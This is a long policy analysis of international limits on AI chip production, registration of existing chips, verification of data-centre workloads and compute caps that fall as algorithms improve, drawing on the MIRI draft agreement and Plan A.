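The flat allowance lets the stock rise by 45% in three years before it falls back. To hold the stock constant, a limit would have to match each year's output to the number of chips that owners actually retire. Under the MIRI agreement, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so factories could be allowed to make one H100-equivalent for each one certified destroyed.

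The full halt does little at first, with 85% of the stock remaining after three years and most of the fall coming in the fifth. The decline would be slower in practice, because companies often retire working chips when better ones come out, and no better ones would come out during a halt. A government that wants a longer breakout time within the first few years would also have to deal with existing chips.

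Without a limit, growth of 2.5-fold a year would take the stock from 20 million to more than 300 million in three years. Capping growth at 10% a year would allow about 27 million, slightly less than the flat replacement allowance in the table.

The real figures are already higher than those in the example. Epoch AI put the stock at more than 15 million in early 2026. If it has since grown as fast as sales had been growing, it passed 20 million before the middle of the year and is now around 35 million, which would need an average of 7 million replacements a year. Broadcom's third-quarter shipments alone ran at a rate of 8 million a year. One supplier could therefore make all the replacements the world was allowed, and a limit at that level would mean closing or converting most of the industry's AI capacity.

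### Why the limit has to count speed

A limit on the number of chips would fail because chips keep improving. Suppose the world had 20 million H100s, and owners replaced each one with a chip three times as fast when it wore out. After five years there would still be 20 million chips, but they would have the computing power of 60 million H100s. If the limit were set in H100-equivalents instead, a chip three times as fast would use three times as much of the allowance.

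H100-equivalents are a simplification, because a chip's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its speed. According to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), speed matters most directly for training and is also a strong proxy for how well a chip runs models. But when US export rules limited the processing performance of chips sold to China, Nvidia designed the H20, which does far less arithmetic than an H100 but has faster memory, so it is well suited to running large models. A production limit would encourage similar designs. To prevent this, regulators could rate each chip by its strongest relevant feature or set a separate limit on HBM.

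Article VIII of the MIRI agreement also restricts research into better ways to make AI-relevant chips and into faster or more efficient designs. Scher and colleagues give two reasons to restrict this research even if the production limit already counts speed. First, more efficient chips use less electricity for the same computing power, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Second, monitoring works largely because advanced chipmaking is complicated and happens in few places, and research into simpler manufacturing could change that.

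The restriction also keeps unused chip designs from accumulating. If engineers spent a ten-year pause designing a chip five times as fast, and a production limit kept factories from making many of them, the design would still be ready when the limit ended. The same fabs could then produce up to five times as much computing power from the same number of wafers. Chip designs can accumulate during a pause just as training algorithms can, but using a new design takes a working factory and months of production.

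Enforcement would cover a large industry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. They suggest monitoring the companies instead of individual engineers, since a small group could not build a fab without these companies. The harder problem may be deciding which research to restrict. Phone and laptop makers want smaller, more efficient transistors, and advances in making them would usually help AI chips too. Regulators could restrict AI chip design fairly narrowly, but a strict rule on fabrication would slow progress across the semiconductor industry.

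### Plan A's tradable permits

Under Plan A, the participating countries agree to let production of computing hardware and robots grow no more than fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review that quotes the scenario at length. Chip sales have recently grown 2.5-fold, so the limit would not restrict production at today's pace. It is meant for a world in which AI and robots build factories far faster than people can. The 2032 cap for the United States alone is 5 billion H100-equivalents, roughly 300 times the world's stock in early 2026.

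*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a scheme in which companies need permits to add computing power or robots. Governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to help fund a dividend to citizens. Demand is so strong that permits become the main constraint on growth, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Trading lets chips go to whoever values them most, without officials having to judge every use. In a pause this could also be a weakness, because the companies willing to pay most might be those hoping to train frontier models when the pause ends.

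*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a market of this kind to reward efficiency, because the race for scale has shut out academics and smaller companies and raised energy use. During a pause, however, rewarding efficiency would be a problem. When chips are scarce, every company gains more from methods that need fewer of them, so a limit on hardware may speed up algorithmic progress unless other rules restrain it.

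Tom Davidson at Forethought fears that the growth Plan A permits would lead to a faster intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, if the deal collapses. *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that speed is the main source of risk. By the time of a collapse, researchers would have had extra years to learn how to align AI, and that might matter more. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that under the plan, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's computing hardware. That would help only if one of them acted before the other had trained anything dangerous. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, argues that a version of the plan that limited compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. The supply chain supports this view because inspectors can count chips at a few factories, which they cannot do with algorithmic ideas.

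*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why Plan A would mostly leave the chips in phones, laptops and game consoles alone. These chips are small and have slow connections, so they are poor at training large models. The largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world today, more than anyone could gather in secret.

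This protection weakens as people buy more devices. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would require tradable permits for consumer chips, a redesign that prevents them from training AI, or permits only for chips without the redesign. At current growth rates this would happen in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could bring it forward. The most powerful desktop graphics cards are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips, so a workable limit would probably have to count them as AI chips, even when gamers buy them.

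### Idle factories

Paragraph 7 of the MIRI agreement is meant to prevent excess production capacity, but it limits output rather than capacity. In the example above, the factories would have been making about 18 million H100-equivalents a year when the limit began. If the limit were 4 million, more than three quarters of their capacity would stand idle, and a return to full production would nearly double the stock within a year. A low limit would at least discourage companies from building more factories, which PauseAI says cost $10 billion to $20 billion each.

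Idle production lines would lose some of their value over time, because they depend on engineers who adjust them continually and on suppliers who may go out of business without orders. Krueger notes that no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip, only the company as a whole. If its teams dispersed, restarting might take years even with every machine in place. That would lengthen breakout time but also make it harder to resume production gradually and safely when governments wanted to.

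Governments could speed up this decline by removing machines or dismantling factories under supervision. Converting AI chip lines to make phone or computer chips would be cheaper and keep people employed, but a company could convert them back, as manufacturers switched from gaming chips to AI chips after 2022. HBM and packaging plants may be better candidates for closure, because they serve fewer other markets and any rapid expansion of AI chip production would need them.

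The MIRI agreement restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more than sales of AI chips, for a similar reason. Sales of AI chips between member countries have a presumption of approval, since the chips will be obsolete in a few years. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the consensus of the Executive Council, because a country could join the agreement, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw.

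In Plan A, robots make the problem worse because a large robot workforce could rebuild fabs quickly after a collapse. The plan limits robots partly for this reason. *Plan A by AI 2040* considers the danger small at first but growing, and suggests leaving the robot limit out of the main deal for a year or two. It expects the limit to be the hardest part to negotiate because there is no obvious way to divide the allowance. The United States would object to shares based on existing robot numbers, where China leads, and a limit per head would reduce that lead. The positions would be reversed for AI chips, where the United States leads.

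### China's supply chain

China could keep making some AI chips even if every foreign supplier stopped. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines but makes chips with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. In 2024 PauseAI estimated that SMIC's AI chips were about three years behind those made with EUV and noted that a large share of its output was defective. IFP says China still depends on foreign suppliers for HBM and the more advanced "immersion" type of DUV machine, and has urged the US government to tighten controls on both.

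The United States and its allies can use these dependencies to slow China by withholding machines and memory, but doing so gives China a strong reason to develop its own. Under a joint agreement, inspectors would need access to SMIC and its suppliers, just as they would to TSMC. China would also have to accept that the Executive Council, where the United States has a seat, could keep refusing it EUV machines. Chinese negotiators might reasonably see that as making their country's disadvantage permanent, and could demand equal cuts in American and Taiwanese capacity in return.

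### Objections from industry and customers

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that factories and large buyers would only have to register, keep records and accept inspections, much as makers and sellers of controlled medicines already do. It replies to the many critics of Plan A who said that regulating chips would require a global surveillance state. It guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. It also reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules, tied to a plan to sell certain chips to China, that require chipmakers to check their customers and have an outside laboratory confirm each chip's performance. A limit on H100-equivalents would need similar tests.

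That reply works well for tracking but is not enough for a limit on quantity. Inspections add a small cost to each chip, whereas a binding limit creates scarcity, and buyers bid up the price of the chips that factories may still make. In the example, producers would give up sales of about 14 million H100-equivalents a year, worth about $440 billion at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100. Newer chips provide the same speed for less money, so the true loss would be lower, but it would still be large enough to threaten companies that have borrowed because they expected growth. Scher and colleagues acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets but think the danger from superintelligence justifies them. Krueger proposes government buyouts but does not estimate their cost.

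A 2025 US rule shows how companies can get around a limit that does not cover total production. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how the rule put countries into three groups and strictly capped how many advanced chips the middle group could buy. SemiAnalysis, in *2025 AI diffusion export controls Microsoft regulatory capture Oracle tears*, expected that the rule might not reduce total shipments much, because companies would build more data centres in countries without caps, though it did expect reduced access to China to cost Nvidia a lot. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. A limit at the factory would be harder to get around, because moving a data centre to another country does not create more chips.

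Customers would lose computing power for harmless purposes, including medical research and ordinary office work. Krueger replies that consumers would mostly give up AI itself, since phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. This will not reassure the many people and businesses that now depend on AI. They could keep using existing models under the MIRI agreement, but demand would keep growing while the number of chips stayed nearly fixed.

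Better software could relieve some of this pressure. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports that the price of running AI models has been falling about 40-fold a year, much faster than the price of chips. If that continued, a fixed stock of chips could serve many more customers. But the MIRI agreement would restrict much of the research behind these savings, because methods that make models cheaper to run can also make them more capable. The Executive Council could allow more chips for approved uses, as paragraph 7 permits, but there would then be more chips to seize if the agreement failed.

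For now, the governments that control the supply chain are trying to expand it. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported in June that 35 countries had signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the technology needed to build AI. Its members include the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Together with the United States and Taiwan, these countries could block most advanced chip production. Many of their officials already meet to coordinate supplies, though they would need a very different reason to coordinate limits.

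## What should happen to the AI chips that already exist?

A limit on production does not affect the chips that companies already own. In the earlier example, 85% of the stock still worked three years after a complete halt in production. The existing stock is also far larger than a strict pause would allow anyone to use for training. At the working speed that Scher and colleagues assume for each chip, a 100-day run on the 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the Colossus 2 data centre could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP. The MIRI agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the hardware part of the overhang would be a factor of about 10,000 on the first day of the pause.

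The treaty mainly responds by consolidating AI chips in declared facilities where inspectors can watch them. The chips stay just as powerful, so the overhang does not shrink. But a government would find it harder to use the chips in secret, and other countries could disable them more easily if the government used them openly. Plan A relies on the same vulnerability, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

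### From declaration to destruction

Article V of the MIRI agreement requires each country to declare every "covered chip cluster". A cluster is covered if its AI chips have more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if their owner networks them to work on a task together. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be covered. Smaller sets could stay where they are without monitoring, as long as nobody combined them or moved them to avoid inspection.

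Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and send a register to the treaty's technical body. The register would list the chips' locations, types and quantities, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would need to be able to reach each site quickly, for example within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a country had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could require it to move the chips into fewer sites.

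Owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay in place, with cameras and tamper-proof equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, or buy the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

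Once the chips were registered, moving them would require approval. A country would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, at home or abroad, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, the owner could move chips first and report it afterwards.

Article VII covers how the chips are used. Operators would declare their workloads, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check the declarations. Inspectors on site would also use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. The technical body could slow the connections between chips to hinder training, which with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than running a finished model. If inspectors still could not tell whether the chips were being used for prohibited work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

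A chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Owners would need permission to salvage or resell parts, since someone might otherwise repair supposedly broken chips and use them elsewhere.

### Where the 16-chip line comes from

The treaty requires approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibits those above 10²⁴. Inspectors cannot monitor every computer, so the limit on undeclared clusters must be low enough that a prohibited run on unmonitored hardware would be impractically slow.

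An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, which brings the working speed back to about 9.89 × 10¹⁴. For 16 chips, the calculation is

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.2 million seconds ≈ 2 years

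The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold in a week without anyone noticing, but would need two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. Using 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation would double both times.

Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that few private individuals would exceed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, though a university department or a small company might have that much computing power. A lower limit would cover more owners and be harder to enforce, but the researchers say the technical body might eventually have to reduce it to eight H100s.

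The line would become too loose if training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, after three years a single H100 could do more than 16 can do now. Scher and colleagues therefore argue for restricting research, because otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The owners of several small clusters might also try to train a model together over the internet. The limits on memory and connection speed are meant to make this difficult, and the treaty would restrict research into training methods that make it easier.

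### Finding the chips

An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Large data centres need substations and transmission lines, and give off heat that satellites can detect. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think authorities could find clusters of each size, alongside the timetable from an appendix to their treaty. The power figures cover only the chips, and newer chips use less power for the same speed.

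| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding | Deadline in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2.8 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters, whereas Article V allows 120 days for all of them. The longer period looks more realistic. It would also do limited harm. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in about four months, but it would need 32 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Most AI chips are in a small number of very large facilities, so inspectors could be monitoring most of them within days.

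To find smaller clusters, authorities would rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build and maintain data centres. They could also encourage whistleblowers and run sting operations against smugglers. These methods work best when the government wants to find the chips. If a government were hiding its own chips, the officials who should be searching for them would be helping to hide them. Foreign inspectors would then depend on satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers and the right to demand inspections of suspicious sites.

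Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, would similarly have the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace existing ones through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each country's auditors could inspect the other's. Plan A estimates that the two governments could account for at least 98.5% of existing chips.

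If the world's stock is now around 35 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be about 525,000. That is a third of the capacity of Colossus 2, although according to the plan's calculations, a secret project of this kind would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Smuggling is one reason to doubt that the remainder would be so small. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the upper figure is nearly 3% of the current stock. A cooperative Chinese government could presumably find many of these chips, but the 98.5% figure is supposed to hold even if each side cheats as much as it can.

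The percentage also matters less than the number of chips it represents. Scher and colleagues point out that a hidden project is no less dangerous when the rest of the world has more chips. But if inspectors track all new chips from the factory, the hidden stock cannot easily grow, and it will shrink as chips fail.

### Telling what the chips are doing

In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought that inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be off. Existing chips had security features that might support remote monitoring, but a capable state could probably defeat them, and an owner could decline to install the necessary update. Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough for use between states that distrust each other, and they had seen no significant progress since. They were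 more hopeful about retrofitting, which they thought could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

Companies have since made some progress on locating chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia would require location checks at foreign companies that rent out AI chips, though Nvidia gave no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to identify the building that houses it.

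Working out what a chip is computing is harder. One approach is to measure the chip from outside, so that inspectors need not trust its software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a sensor around a GPU's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, running models or training. A program learned what the current looked like during permitted activities and flagged anything that did not match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson used five different methods to disguise it. When training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

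The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. A more serious problem is that the method depends on an initial recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chip does while they record it.

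Another approach is to check the work that operators declare. The hardware engineering company Amodo is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system taps the rack's network traffic and recomputes work to check it. Cryptography might make recomputation unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Inspectors could use such proofs to confirm that a data centre was serving an approved model. The proofs would not cover any other work the chips did, so inspectors would still need to know how much computing the site could perform and whether the declared work used it all.

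These tools mainly help confirm that chips are running only finished models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, contrasts this with verifying that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue. Plan A would start with the easier task and add verified training later. Lui warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into the easier task alone.

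Auditing company records could show how much computing goes to each activity. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload. They conclude that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to help slow AI research, but not to enforce a low ceiling on training. In a company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a 6% error is 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

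None of this is ready for a treaty. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as in its infancy and short of talent, funding and coordination. But interest is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on verification in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in July to support international work on tools for pacing AI development.

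*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026), concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Better verification tools would let them turn back on. Article VII's power-off rule could therefore apply to many data centres at first, even though the treaty is meant to let existing AI services continue.

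### Keep, switch off or destroy?

Governments could let the chips run existing models, switch them off or destroy them, and the choice affects breakout time. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so the table gives rough breakout times for a training run as large as today's biggest.

| What happens to the chips | Breakout time | Economic loss | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
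| They keep running existing models | Weeks to months | New models and much of the industry's expected growth | Immediate |
| Owners switch them off | Slightly longer, unless another party controls the restart | Also existing AI services | Days to months |
| Governments destroy them, but factories remain | Longer by weeks or months | Also the chips themselves | A year or more |
| Governments destroy the chips and dismantle the supply chain | A decade or more | Also the factories, and other products that depend on them | Very slow |

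Keeping the chips on gives the shortest breakout time. A government could expel the inspectors, restore fast connections and start training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 12 days on 100,000 H100s. To slow an open departure, the treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the country would have to hand over or disable its clusters under supervision. But a government that wanted to race would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

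Switching the chips off makes inspection much simpler, because inspectors only have to confirm that no power is flowing. But a shutdown adds little to breakout time if the same government can switch the chips back on. The parties could lengthen it by giving each other control of the restart. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate the hardware, though their draft requires none of these.

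A long shutdown could also add to the overhang, because chips probably last longer in storage than in constant use. When the pause ended, developers could still have chips that would otherwise have worn out. Governments could avoid this by destroying some of the stored chips each year.

Destroying the chips removes them for good only if factories cannot replace them. In the earlier example, with production limited to 4 million H100-equivalents a year, a government that controlled the factories could collect 100,000 new chips in about nine days. At full production, the factories could replace the entire stock in just over a year. Breakout would take a decade or more only if governments also dismantled the supply chain and algorithms didn't improve much. Other countries would notice an attempt to rebuild the industry and could stop it.

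The financial loss would be very large. At the 2025 price of an H100, a stock of 35 million would be worth at most about $1.1 trillion. The think tank CNAS (2026) says five American technology companies plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects this year, mostly on AI infrastructure. If the chips were idled, their owners would at least keep hardware they might use again. If governments destroyed the chips, taxpayers or shareholders would bear the loss. Customers would lose their AI services in both cases.

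Scher and colleagues would keep the chips running for political as well as economic reasons. Countries that join their proposed agreement could still own AI chips and use them under supervision, while other countries would face restrictions on buying them. Fewer governments would want to join if they had to give up all their AI hardware. Scher and colleagues also trust verification, backed by enforcement, to prevent misuse.

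That judgement depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they did not think existing models could speed up AI research enough for that difficulty to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since, and the draft warns that monitoring gets harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement. If the models in use can do much of AI researchers' work, letting the chips run means that inspectors have to monitor what the models are asked to do, which is a bigger and more intrusive job than checking for training.

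Destroying the chips makes more sense if one doubts that inspections would last. Destruction would also reduce the need for surveillance, as Krueger argues. But a government can still destroy chips later if verification fails, while it cannot quickly replace chips it destroyed by mistake. This favours first consolidating the chips and shutting down sites where inspectors cannot verify how they are used, then restarting those sites as verification tools improve. The argument for waiting is weaker if political support for a pause would last only a few months, because the chance to destroy the chips might not come again.

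### The surveillance objection

Critics of Plan A also object that tracking the world's AI chips would amount to mass surveillance. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander replies by comparing chip rules to those for controlled medicines, which annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages but have not put the whole population under surveillance. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because they involve fewer and larger companies. Alexander guesses that the AI chip industry would move from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th for regulatory burden.

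Alexander also argues that critics overlook the surveillance they already accept. Banks check whom their customers pay. OpenAI staff read some users' conversations and debated whether to tell the police about one user, who months later killed eight people in Canada. Plan A would reduce the monitoring of AI conversations by barring consumer AI services from retaining data. Alexander concedes that the plan would also reduce freedom by stopping companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and possibly by limiting consumer chips.

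The comparison with medicines works best for the largest companies. Alexander notes that bans on cocaine led to police raids and drug cartels, and chips already have a black market. As the search moved to smaller clusters, enforcement could become more like policing illegal drugs than inspecting a pharmacy. The MIRI agreement goes further in this direction than the rules Alexander defends. It would cover clusters worth about $500,000, use sting operations and informants to find them, and monitor researchers as well as hardware.

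Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, so they recommend narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. They also argue that an unrestricted race poses a greater danger of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people might end up controlling superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon.

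Inspecting data centres also raises a privacy problem, because the chips process medical records, business secrets and military data. Checking a declared workload by rerunning it requires someone to keep the inputs at least until the check is complete, which conflicts with a strict promise to retain nothing. Cryptographic proofs could reduce this conflict by letting an operator prove which model it ran without showing inspectors what users wrote. For military and intelligence sites, the MIRI agreement would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Countries without such exemptions might see this as unfair, and inspectors would have the least access to some of the sites that rivals most wanted to inspect.

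## Should a compute cap fall as algorithms improve?

A compute cap gets looser every year if training methods keep improving. The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, after three years a run at that limit would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To hold capability steady, a government would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. The cap would eventually be so low that a handful of chips could exceed it, and the overhang would grow faster than under a fixed cap.

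### From Yudkowsky's ceiling to the MIRI thresholds

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this was far too little and called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would cap training compute, with no exception for their own militaries, and lower the cap over the years to offset better algorithms. Yudkowsky did not specify a starting level or a rate of decline.

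The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would initially prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Member states would review the upper limit at least once a year, because dangerous systems are expected to need less compute over time. They would also negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust both limits. The agency could lift the upper limit if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Miotti expects the limits to fall but doesn't say by how much.

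*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes hard limits on the compute used to train a model and on how fast the model runs. Aguirre, a physicist, suggests that AI may go from rivalling people to surpassing them at about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, roughly what GPT-4 took. Chips could help enforce the limits by stopping after a set amount of computation until a regulator renewed their licence. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms might in time require a lower limit, or make the amount of compute largely irrelevant. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. Aguirre writes that if the same holds for the most capable AI systems, a cap would not be useful for very long.

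The MIRI agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It also limits post-training, the further training of a model after its main training run, to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set this limit with older models in mind, because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could stop developers from making large changes to them. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

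The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately low. A run of that size cost about $1 million in 2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times as much compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a cautious limit, well below the frontier, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. The institute also expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ with the old methods. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times what GPT-4 took, and much of the safety margin would be gone before the treaty began.

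### Who could change the limits

The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council.

This is much faster than Miotti's yearly conference, but the original cap returns unless both governments agree to the change. If they deadlock while algorithms are improving, permitted models become more capable. A treaty could instead lower the cap automatically each year unless both governments voted to leave it unchanged. Neither Miotti's draft nor the MIRI agreement does this.

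A single government could still tighten the rules in practice. Every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. Either government could therefore block a run it thought too efficient, even if the other had vetoed a lower cap.

### What mid-size runs would reveal

Inspectors could also use runs in this range to tell whether algorithms were still improving. Before training begins, the developer must report how much compute it plans to use and let the technical body examine its code and data. Inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A new technique would be evidence that somebody had done prohibited research. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model during and after training, and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

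The results would help even if inspectors recognised nothing new in the code. Suppose that when the treaty began, developers needed 9 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a year later a monitored run reached it with 3 × 10²³. Efficiency would have tripled, perhaps through better data or many small changes. The Director-General could then cut the threshold by two thirds.

This would work better for progress that spreads informally than for a secret project. A developer with a valuable illegal method would have little reason to show it to inspectors, and could use it on hidden chips or in runs below 10²² FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that its thresholds are a gamble that no illicit research will make superintelligence possible with less than 10²² FLOP.

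### How fast algorithms are improving

To hold capability steady, regulators would need to know how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. In August 2026, Peter Barnett of MIRI cited a range of threefold to 60-fold a year in *The Closing Window*. Over three years, a cap that tracked these estimates would shrink by a factor of 27 at the low end and 216,000 at the high end.

Several estimates are close to the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that imply the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls by a factor of roughly three to four a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. However, a cap on training compute requires an estimate of training efficiency,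 and Tadepalli relies mainly on the compute needed to run models, because the paper is about how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips.

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models gave the annual fall in the compute needed to reach that score. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier research, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% confidence interval from 2 to 200.

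A commenter objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter still thought the method unreliable, because the rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. But both agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year, and the commenter predicted a fall of about 13-fold.

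The estimates differ partly because Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model. They can use that model to write training data, or distil it by training a smaller model to imitate its outputs. Progress at the frontier is probably slower because there is no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a known level of capability without giving developers access to a higher one.

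Both rates would matter for a cap. The MIRI agreement leaves the best existing models in use but limits new ones to a much smaller scale. Developers could learn from the existing models and improve at the faster rate until new models caught up. After that, they would depend more on new ideas. A cap far below the frontier might therefore have to fall quickly at first and more slowly later.

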